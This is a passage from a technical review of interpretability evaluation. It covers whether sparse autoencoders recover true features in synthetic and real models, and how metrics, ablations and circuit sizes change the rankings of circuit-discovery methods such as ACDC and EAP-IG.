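| Matryoshka | 20 | 0.773 | 0.309 |

Ranking the eight SAEs by explained variance gives almost the same order as ranking them by MMCS, with one neighbouring pair swapped, so reconstruction was a good guide here to which SAE had found more of the features. It was a poor guide to how much each SAE had found, since an explained variance of 0.89 can go with an MMCS of only about 0.5.

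### Near-perfect reconstruction with too many latents

Plascencia's 200 standard SAEs had reconstruction errors of at most around 0.1% of a typical sample's squared length, yet none recovered all 256 features. Across all 200 runs, only 0.4% of the possible matches reached a cosine of 0.95. The table shows the runs in which half of the features belonged to nested pairs, like "dog" and "golden retriever". I converted the reported densities into numbers of active latents.

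| Sparsity penalty | Latents | Median best cosine | Features matched at 0.95 | Active latents per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 256 | 0.472 | 0.0% | 80 |
| 0.0003 | 256 | 0.512 | 0.1% | 75 |
| 0.001 | 256 | 0.572 | 0.1% | 78 |
| 0.003 | 256 | 0.727 | 0.5% | 115 |
| 0.01 | 256 | 0.584 | 0.0% | 122 |
| 0.001 | 512 | 0.712 | 3.6% | 120 |

The true number of active features is about six. With 75 or more active latents in a 64-dimensional space, almost any set of directions can reconstruct a sample, so the low error says very little about whether the directions are right. (The count includes activations as small as $10^{-8}$, so some of these latents contribute almost nothing.)

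Increasing the penalty up to 0.003 improved the directions. At 0.01, the directions got worse, activations shrank, and more latents became active. Doubling the dictionary at a penalty of 0.001 produced the largest gain in matches of any single change.

Longer training barely helped. Doubling the number of updates raised the best median cosine from 0.727 to 0.729, and the more usual small-batch training reached 0.739. Plascencia then trained 3,300 more SAEs on small batches, covering every planned setting. None recovered all the features, and the best setting recovered 4.6% of them on average. A third of these SAEs had only 128 latents, too few to recover every feature. All the experiments used one random draw of true features and one type of SAE, so they don't show whether TopK would have done better on this data.

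Neither study found an SAE that learned the wrong features while reconstructing the data almost perfectly with the right number of active latents. The three failing types in *Sanity Checks* left around 30% of the variance unexplained, and Plascencia's SAEs activated far too many latents. Both results are therefore consistent with Song and colleagues' theorem that, under certain conditions, only the true dictionary can reconstruct the data perfectly at the right sparsity. But nobody knows the right sparsity for a language model, or how much variance an SAE with the right features would explain, so there is no target to compare with an SAE that explains, say, 85% of the variance with 160 active latents.

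### Why many dictionaries do almost equally well

A large random dictionary can reconstruct quite well. In 100 dimensions, the best of 3,200 random directions has a cosine of about 0.35 with any given vector, so subtracting the vector's component along it removes about 12% of the squared length. Twenty steps that each removed 12% of what remained would remove over 90% in total. This estimate is optimistic, because later steps would remove a smaller share and an SAE's encoder has to choose all its latents at once, but it still makes 70% look less impressive.

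The true directions also help less than one might expect, because the encoder has to work out which features are present. Suppose it measures the activation along each true direction. A feature that is present adds about 1 to its own reading, but the other 19 present features add noise with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{19/100}=0.44$. With 3,180 absent features, more than half of the 20 highest readings would probably come from features that aren't there. A trained encoder can do better, but it may do just as well with a different dictionary as with the true one.

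For nested features, there can be an exact tie. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, use an identity that holds for any $\lambda\ge 0$:

$$z_1a_1+z_2a_2=(z_1+\lambda z_2)\,a_1+z_2\,(a_2-\lambda a_1).$$

Let $a_1$ be the direction for "dog" and $a_2$ the direction for "golden retriever", with $z_1$ and $z_2$ the amounts present. Since every golden retriever is a dog, a different pair of directions can give the same reconstruction with the same latents active at the same times. A TopK SAE's training objective therefore doesn't favor the true directions.

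The wrong dictionary can have a lower loss than the right one. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) generated activations from two equally common clusters, for which the ideal SAE needs only two latents. For any sparsity penalty, even with unlimited data, a suitable random dictionary with enough latents has a lower total loss than the ideal SAE.

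### Random baselines on a real model

To test the usual evaluations on Gemma-2-2B, *Sanity Checks* compares fully trained SAEs with three baselines that restrict what training can change:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions, so only the encoder learns.
- A soft-frozen decoder can adjust each direction but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, so training can change only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

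The scores below are for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents, 160 of them active on average. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that detects a concept from a single latent, where guessing scores 0.5. The score for the editing test, RAVEL, averages success at changing one fact about a city with success at leaving other facts unchanged.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
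|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The claim that the baselines match trained SAEs relies on comparing the SAEs with the best baseline for each test. The frozen decoder comes close on probing and the soft-frozen decoder comes close on editing, but no single baseline comes close on every test. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

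The editing results on the other two layers are not very informative. The fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 there, barely above the 0.5 for an edit that does nothing, so a baseline could match them with almost no effect.

The soft-frozen decoder is also not fully random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with a true feature, compared with about 0.1 by chance in this model's 2,304 dimensions. The researchers calculate that a given feature has almost no chance of lying within the permitted range of any starting point, which makes a close match very unlikely but doesn't rule out a useful partial one.

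A stricter limit supports their argument better. When each latent had to keep a cosine of at least 0.95 with its starting point, its cosine with a true feature could reach only about 0.3. Explained variance fell to 0.69, but editing still scored 0.68 and probing 0.64. Latents can evidently do fairly well on these tests even when they are poorly aligned with the true features.

The researchers suspect that ordinary SAEs also stay close to their random starting points. In one run, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5% of training, when most directions had barely moved, and it ended at 0.86. But not every latent can still be close to its starting point at the end of training. If two SAEs with different starting points both moved a latent towards the same feature as far as the 0.8 limit allows, the two latents would have a cosine of only about 0.36. Paulo and Belrose found that 42% of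 latents in Pythia matched across runs at 0.7 or more, which means many of those latents must have moved much further.

### When theory guarantees recovery

In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the data determine the true features up to reordering, rescaling and splitting. Each sample must contain only a few features, their coefficients must be nonnegative and not too small, and their directions must be nearly orthogonal. Any two features must also rarely occur together. With $n$ features, the fraction of one feature's occurrences that include the other must be well below $1/\sqrt n$.

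In their experiments with 256 features, recovery fell sharply as this share approached 1/16. For the 16,384 features in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, the threshold would be 1/128, or 0.8%. Language is unlikely to satisfy this condition because related concepts often occur together.

Training may not find the features even when the data determine them. When the features in *Sanity Checks* are equally common, any two coincide in about 0.6% of either one's occurrences, which is below the 1.8% threshold. The data therefore satisfy the co-occurrence condition, but three of the four SAE types still failed to find the features.

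Chen and colleagues also prove that a simplified version of their own training method finds every feature. The proof assumes random Gaussian feature directions, similar feature frequencies, and outputs so small that the latents don't affect one another's training. It also needs a very wide SAE, with roughly

$$M\ge n\,(1/p)^{1/h^2}$$

latents, where $p$ is the share of inputs on which each latent is active and $h$ measures the size of a feature's coefficients. For 384 features, three equally strong features per sample and $p=0.01$, this comes to 384 million latents. Their experiments at this scale used 1,024. They think fewer latents are enough in practice because once one latent has learned a feature, the others have less reason to learn it too.

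Peng and colleagues have a guarantee that doesn't depend on the training method and covers dictionaries that are too small. Let $p_i$ be the probability that feature $i$ is present, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these probabilities over all features except the $m$ most common. A dictionary with $m$ latents recovers every feature for which

$$p_i\ge C\,T(m),$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary. In other words, it recovers features that are common compared with everything it has no room for. The dictionary must use the right number of active latents, and its error must be within a constant factor of the best possible for its size. The features must not always occur together, though a separate theorem covers nested features. That theorem guarantees latents that are active at the right times, not the right directions.

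The guarantee can cover very few features. If the probability of a feature falls with the square of its rank, the number of guaranteed features grows only as $\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of latents. With 131,072 latents, the guarantee would cover on the order of 360 features. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees.

The theory also predicts that larger SAEs will keep the common features that smaller ones find. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match of at least 0.7 in each of five larger SAEs. SAEs trained on different data shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

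A latent for words starting with "a" became less accurate as the SAE grew, then improved again at the largest sizes. The dip vanished when the smaller SAEs had as many active latents as the largest ones, which suggests that too few active latents can cause features to split.

This is good evidence that SAEs find some stable structure, at least in embeddings. It doesn't show that ordinary SAEs meet the theorem's conditions, since nobody knows the right number of active latents or how close a trained SAE comes to the lowest possible error. Stable features could also be consistently wrong, as discussed in the section on matching.

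### Scoring features by the edits they allow

Makelov and colleagues used labels to build a reference for a real model. For the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, they described each prompt by the indirect object's name, the subject's name, and which name came first. The feature for a value, such as "the indirect object is Mary", is the average activation over prompts with that value minus the average over all prompts. Three features are then enough to approximate an activation.

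To change Mary to Anne, one subtracts the "Mary" feature and adds the "Anne" feature. One can find the correct result by running the model on a prompt that says Anne and pasting in its activations. The supervised edits led to the same prediction as this replacement more than 80% of the time. But for the subject's name, making no edit often did nearly as well, so that test is less informative.

For SAEs, a greedy search chose which latents to remove and add, without needing to know what they meant. Edits using SAEs trained only on prompts for this task could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object, but they required more changes than edits using the supervised features. With SAEs trained on general web text, edits often required changing 32 or more latents. These SAEs did no better than task-specific SAEs with frozen random decoders, although both kinds of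 trained SAE had many latents that looked interpretable. SAE latents also had weak results on MIB, but Makelov and colleagues did not tune their SAEs thoroughly.

The SAEs missed some features that affected the output about as much as ones they found. In the queries of one name-mover head, removing either name's features changed the logit difference by about 0.5, but the SAEs found latents for many indirect objects and few subjects. The subject features were slightly smaller, and when the researchers shrank the indirect object features, the SAEs found latents for more subjects. A reconstruction objective favours features that account for more of the activation's length, even if smaller ones matter as much to the output.

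Geometric matching and editing can also give different results for a good dictionary. Makelov and colleagues imagine one that represents each name as a large gender feature plus a small correction for the individual name. Changing a name takes at most two swaps, so the dictionary is nearly as good for editing as the supervised one. If the gender part is three times as long as the correction and orthogonal to it, the correction has a cosine of only 0.32 with the full name feature, while the gender direction has a cosine of 0.95 with every name of that gender. MMCS would be excellent even though a one-to-one match would be poor, and neither score would describe the dictionary well.

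This example is hypothetical, and they did not measure how closely cosine similarity and editing success agree across real latents. The closest evidence is the moderate correlation between cosine similarity and ablation effects in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*.

The supervised reference also has a weakness, because people choose its labels. Tests can rule out some choices, such as describing prompts by their first, second and third names, which approximated the model's behaviour poorly. But features for combinations of name and order worked about as well as separate features for name and order, so passing the tests doesn't identify one correct set.

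### What a low synthetic score says about a language model

Synthetic data is a minimum test of a training method, so a low matching score on it is evidence against the method. But we can't use the score alone to estimate what share of a language model's latents are wrong, because how well the score applies to the model depends on how closely the synthetic data generator resembles it.

Some generators may produce data that is harder to separate into features than real activations are. The noise that other active features add along any one direction is about 0.44 times the size of a typical feature in *Sanity Checks* and about 0.2 times in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark. In Gemma-2-2B it would be about 0.26 times if 160 equally strong features were active in random directions, but 160 is the SAE's setting, and the model's true number is unknown. However, real features are likely to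 be more correlated than the independent ones in *Sanity Checks*, which would make them harder to separate.

It is also unclear whether TopK's success in the synthetic setup carries over to Gemma. There, the gap in scores between frozen and trained versions was about the same for TopK as for the other types, and the researchers conclude that TopK's advantage is an artifact of the synthetic setup. But if, as their own results indicate, probing, editing and interpretability scores can't show whether an SAE has found the right features, similar scores on those tests can't show that TopK has lost its advantage.

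## How far the choice of metric decides which method wins

Published comparisons of circuit-discovery methods often disagree about which method is best. They usually differ in the ablation, the circuit sizes or the network as well as in the score. Comparisons that change only one of these factors suggest that the score explains only some of the disagreements.

### What a method tries to preserve

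Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC, subnetwork probing and head importance scoring on the indirect object identification (IOI) task under eight combinations of settings. All the results are AUROCs against the published circuit:

| What the method optimises | Ablation | Unit scored | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Corrupted | Edges | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
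| KL divergence | Corrupted | Nodes | 0.880 | 0.842 | 0.668 |
| KL divergence | Zeros | Edges | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.792 |
| KL divergence | Zeros | Nodes | 0.458 | 0.605 | 0.671 |
| Logit difference | Corrupted | Edges | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| Logit difference | Corrupted | Nodes | 0.777 | 0.797 | 0.728 |
| Logit difference | Zeros | Edges | 0.447 | 0.393 | 0.836 |
| Logit difference | Zeros | Nodes | 0.424 | 0.479 | 0.728 |

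With corrupted activations and edge AUROC as the final score, ACDC ranks first and head importance last when the methods use KL divergence. When they use logit difference, the order is exactly reversed. The final score is the same in both cases, so the reversal comes from how the methods search, not from how they are graded.

A search that rewards a high logit difference drops the negative name movers, even though the reference circuit includes them. Conmy and colleagues found IOI circuits with logit differences above 15, compared with about 4 for GPT-2 small. Head importance scoring ignores the sign of a component's estimated effect, so it can rank heads that lower the logit difference highly under either objective, and its AUROC changes much less between the two.

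How much the choice of metric matters depends on the task. Switching to the task's own measure lowers ACDC's AUROC from 0.853 to 0.461 on Greater-Than, but only from 0.982 to 0.972 on Docstring, where ACDC still ranks first.

### Edges, nodes and ablations

Scoring nodes instead of edges changes the ranking of methods on IOI again. With logit difference and corrupted activations, head importance falls from first to last and subnetwork probing moves to first. ACDC's score rises from 0.589 to 0.777, so it had found many of the right heads while missing many of the reference's edges. Those edges came from joining whole classes of heads, so some of them may not matter.

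The three language tasks give 24 such comparisons, of which ACDC wins 12, head importance 8 and subnetwork probing 4. Seven of head importance's eight wins use zero ablation, and I would not rely on them. When head importance optimises the task measure, zero ablation and ablation with corrupted activations give AUROCs that are identical to three decimals on all five tasks, for both edges and nodes. The two ablations use different formulas, so the tables may repeat one set of runs.

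Zhang and colleagues test the scoring ablation more cleanly. They compared four IOI circuits, including one from Edge Pruning, which learns a mask over edges. The three columns after the circuit sizes give normalised faithfulness, where 1 means the circuit matches the model. The last column gives the share of the model's wrong answers that the circuit reproduces under resampling.

| Circuit | Size | Means | Resampling | Learned constants | Errors reproduced |
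|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 | 17.6% |

Edge Pruning's circuit scores furthest from 1 under mean ablation and closest under resampling, while the hand-found circuit goes from second closest to furthest. This is partly because Zhang and colleagues chose the Edge Pruning and EAP-IG circuits for reaching 0.85 under resampling. EAP-IG's circuit is first or second in every column, but it has about 25 times as many edges as Edge Pruning's. A larger circuit leaves fewer edges to ablate, so the replacement values should matter less.

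The last column shows a reversal caused by the score. Under resampling, Edge Pruning's circuit has the best faithfulness but reproduces the fewest errors, while the hand-found circuit has the worst faithfulness but reproduces the second most. The hand-found circuit and ACDC's circuit agree with the model on similar shares of the prompts it gets right (91.2% and 91.5%), yet the hand-found circuit reproduces far more of the model's errors. Making more mistakes therefore can't alone explain its result.

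### When the network changes too

Structural and causal scores appear to conflict sharply in the MIB benchmark. Mueller and colleagues tested exact edge patching, which measures the effect of corrupting each edge instead of estimating it from gradients. The method has the best CMD (the distance from the network's behaviour, averaged over circuit sizes) on IOI in GPT-2 small, but its AUROC is worse than random on a small network trained to contain a known IOI circuit.

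| Method | AUROC, known circuit | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, path through activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, means | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, learned constants | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Uniform gradient sampling (learned mask) | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP, counterfactual values | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, path through inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
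| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Node attribution patching, integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Node attribution patching | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

The Spearman rank correlation measures how far two columns agree on the order of the methods. It is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Leaving out the random circuits gives these values:

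| Columns compared | All ten methods | Without exact patching |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC and CMD on GPT-2 small | −0.03 | 0.35 |
| AUROC and CMD on Qwen-2.5 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| CMD on GPT-2 small and on Qwen-2.5 | 0.47 | 0.89 |

The correlation of about zero between AUROC and CMD on GPT-2 small is not good evidence that the scores conflict, because the network changes along with the score. Exact patching also scores badly on CMD on Qwen-2.5, where it beats only one of the other nine methods, so a change of network is enough to explain exact patching's reversal.

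Without exact patching, the two CMD columns agree closely with each other and less well with AUROC. One reason is information flow routes, a method that includes an edge when the sender's output resembles the receiver's input and runs no interventions. It ties with one version of EAP-IG on AUROC but is far worse on both CMD columns. For these nine methods, either the score or the switch to a small, purpose-built network seems to matter. But with so few methods, a correlation below about 0.7 could easily be due to chance.

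The three versions of plain EAP differ only in the replacement values they use to score edges. Counterfactual values give a CMD of 0.03 on GPT-2 small, compared with about 0.3 for the other two. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because they also run the finished circuits with counterfactual values. The counterfactual version is slightly behind on AUROC, which requires no ablation to compute.

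Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for exact patching's uneven results. It is slow, so they used fewer examples, and it tests edges one at a time, which may not predict the effect of ablating many together. But too few examples should pull an AUROC towards 0.5, not down to 0.28. The second reason is plausible, although plain EAP also scores edges one at a time and gets 0.73.

If exact patching ranks edges badly on some networks, methods that approximate it more closely may do the same. One such method, from Zhang and Wang (2026) in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, corrects gradient estimates for the curvature of the rest of the network. They report that the correction improves the recovery of heads on IOI and Greater-Than.

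### Several scores on the same networks

Tan and colleagues computed structural and causal scores for the same 16 networks with known circuits, which avoids the problem in MIB. The numbers in parentheses are ranks among the seven methods:

| Method | Average precision | CMD | Median AUROC, all thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.581 (2) | 0.043 (1) | 0.979 (1) |
| EAP-IG | 0.615 (1) | 0.054 (3) | 0.975 (2) |
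| Edge subnetwork probing | 0.509 (4) | 0.047 (2) | 0.855 (6) |
| PGExplainer | 0.553 (3) | 0.105 (4) | 0.887 (5) |
| Node subnetwork probing | 0.352 (7) | 0.138 (5) | 0.848 (7) |
| EAP | 0.487 (6) | 0.168 (6) | 0.960 (3) |
| Graph Circuit Learning | 0.489 (5) | 0.179 (7) | 0.945 (4) |

The same four methods rank highest on both average precision and CMD, and the rank correlation between the two metrics is 0.68. Much of the remaining disagreement follows from the methods' training objectives. Graph Circuit Learning (GCL) learns from known edges, and it ranks higher on average precision than on CMD. Both kinds of subnetwork probing learn masks that preserve behaviour, and they rank higher on CMD.

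AUROC agrees less well with CMD (rank correlation 0.29). Edge-level probing ranks second on one metric and sixth on the other, while plain EAP ranks third on AUROC and sixth on CMD. So two structural scores computed from the same reference can differ in how well they predict the causal ranking.

### Which circuit sizes count

The AUROCs in that table use every available threshold. Tan and colleagues' main evaluation instead uses MIB's ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. On a network with 262 edges, the median in their test set, those sizes allow 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 13, 26, 52, 131 and 262 edges. EAP-IG has the highest median AUROC at these sizes, but ACDC ranks first when all thresholds are used, with a lead of only 0.004 over EAP-IG.

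ACDC probably gains because it doesn't rank edges. It returns one circuit for each of 16 thresholds, so under a size limit it has to use a circuit that fits, which may be much smaller than the limit. When circuits are limited to 2% of the edges, median recall is 0.096 for ACDC and 0.500 for EAP-IG. At 10%, the medians are almost equal, at 0.978 and 1.000.

The choice of points also affects how much graph learning appears to help. Removing the connections that GCL uses to pass information lowers median AUROC by 0.020 with ten sizes and by 0.087 with all thresholds. The change of curve may not account for the whole difference, because cross-validation selected a new version of GCL for the second evaluation.

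The conflict over ACDC and EAP-IG on pretrained language models is larger. EAP-IG has the best average performance in MIB, but ACDC did better when *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared the two on its word-copying task at matched circuit sizes. In the four Pythia models with at least 160 million parameters, EAP-IG's circuits kept 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC's kept 79% to 99%. EAP-IG improved only slowly as edges were added. In Pythia-1.4b, it reached an accuracy of 0.60 with five times as many edges as ACDC, which had 0.88.

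These results don't directly contradict each other, because MIB's main comparison doesn't include ACDC. MIB also gives little weight to small circuits. Circuit sizes up to 2% of the edges have a combined weight of 0.034 in CMD, and ACDC's circuits in Pythia-1.4b average only 2.8% of the edges.

Size can't be the whole explanation, though. In Pythia-160m, EAP-IG did badly even with about 12% of the edges. A method that recovered nothing at MIB's sizes up to 10% would have a CMD of at least 0.149, while EAP-IG's CMDs on IOI are between 0.01 and 0.04. The output measure probably matters too, because MIB compares the logits of two answers, while accuracy on the copying task requires the right word to score higher than every other word in the vocabulary.

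The rule for selecting edges may also contribute. Keeping the highest-scoring edges, as the copying study describes, can produce pieces that don't connect into a working circuit. Chen and colleagues, who found the two nearly separate IOI circuits, also report that circuits from plain EAP perform much worse than ACDC circuits of the same size, so ACDC's advantage in small circuits probably extends beyond copying.

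### CPR, CMD and the shared task

A circuit that outscores the network gets a better CPR but a worse CMD, so the two metrics can rank methods differently. In the results from Arad and colleagues, node attribution patching with integrated gradients has the highest CPR on multiple-choice questions in both Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, at 1.71 and 1.87. Its CMDs on those tasks in MIB are 0.29 and 0.33, much worse than the 0.06 and 0.14 for EAP-IG with a path through inputs.

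The two scores apparently don't describe the same circuits. Since faithfulness $f$ can never exceed $1+|1-f|$, any one family of circuits must satisfy

$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk\ \le\ 1+\int_0^1|1-f(C_k)|\,dk=1+\text{CMD}.$$

EAP-IG has a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03 on IOI in GPT-2 small, so the evaluation must use a different family of circuits for each score, presumably by ranking edges by signed effect for CPR and by absolute effect for CMD. The scores can then disagree because of how the edges were selected as well as how the circuits were scored.

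CPR and CMD can't disagree about which method wins on Tan and colleagues' networks. For every method in their results, the two scores add up to 0.999, the width of the range from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, so CPR adds no information beyond CMD. One would expect this sum if circuits almost never outscored the network.

Three teams entered eight new circuit-discovery methods in the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, which used MIB to compare them. One entry, a hybrid ensemble, averages the edge scores of three attribution methods and a learned mask. It had the highest CPR on all three model-task combinations that its team entered, with one tie. Another entry selects edges by integer programming and filters out those whose effect changes sign between resamples of the training data. Arad and colleagues single out this second entry for its CMD scores.

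On CMD, however, no entry beat the best attribution baseline by more than 0.01. CMD weights the half-size circuit so heavily that a change of 0.025 in that circuit's faithfulness would change the score by 0.01.

The integer-programming entry's ranking against EAP-IG also depends on the metric. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, it beat EAP-IG on CPR, 1.22 to 1.05, but did worse on CMD, where lower is better, scoring 0.45 to EAP-IG's 0.14. The test set has only 50 questions, so this may be partly noise. A third entry, which scores whole paths, performs differently across models, as exact patching does. Its CMD on IOI was 0.02 in GPT-2 small and 0.57 in Qwen-2.5.

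### Rankings that have held

Averaging gradients along a path usually does at least as well as using a gradient at a single point. EAP-IG beats plain EAP on all three scores in Tan and colleagues' table. In MIB, when both methods use counterfactual values, the version of EAP-IG with a path through inputs has a better CMD than plain EAP on four of the 11 combinations of model and task, ties on four, and does worse on three, by at most 0.05.

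*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares EAP-IG with EAP-GP, another gradient-based variant, on IOI and Greater-Than in a standard and an adversarially trained model. EAP-IG had the larger area under the faithfulness curve in every case, whether the researchers kept the highest-scoring edges or required connected circuits. On IOI, requiring connected circuits improved both methods and widened EAP-IG's lead.

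ACDC also does well in several settings if it uses KL divergence and the ablation suits the reference. It is in the top two on every score in Tan and colleagues' table. On the repeated-sequence task, Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC had a slight advantage for circuits with more than 20 edges, whether they ablated with corrupted activations or zeros. Scoring the circuits by task loss instead of KL divergence gave very similar results.

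The ranking of ACDC and EAP-IG is much less settled. They are close on small networks with trained-in circuits, and which one is better there depends on the metric. ACDC is far ahead on the copying task at small sizes, but it isn't in MIB's main comparison, so there are few results on other tasks in pretrained models.

### What a robust comparison would report

A convincing comparison would run every method on the same networks and compute a structural and a causal score for each. It would then change one choice at a time, because if the network and the score change together, readers can't tell which one reversed the ranking. If the reference was found by hand, the comparison should also report how the reference behaves when run alone.

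The results should include precision and recall at the size of the reference circuit, and faithfulness at a few small sizes fixed in advance. They can also include an AUROC or CMD, with the value for random circuits. Testing the circuits under a second type of ablation would reveal methods that do well only when the scoring uses the same ablation as their search. Each method should also be scored on at least one metric that it doesn't optimise.

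Repeated runs are necessary because many published gaps between methods are small. In Tan and colleagues' ten-size evaluation, PGExplainer leads GCL by 0.004, while GCL's median varies between random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.014. Chen and colleagues found that reordering the heads within a layer changes ACDC's circuits, and that changing only the names in the prompts changes EAP's. Running more seeds doesn't show how results differ between tasks, so a study should also compare methods task by task and give a confidence interval for the average difference. If that interval includes zero, the methods should share a rank.
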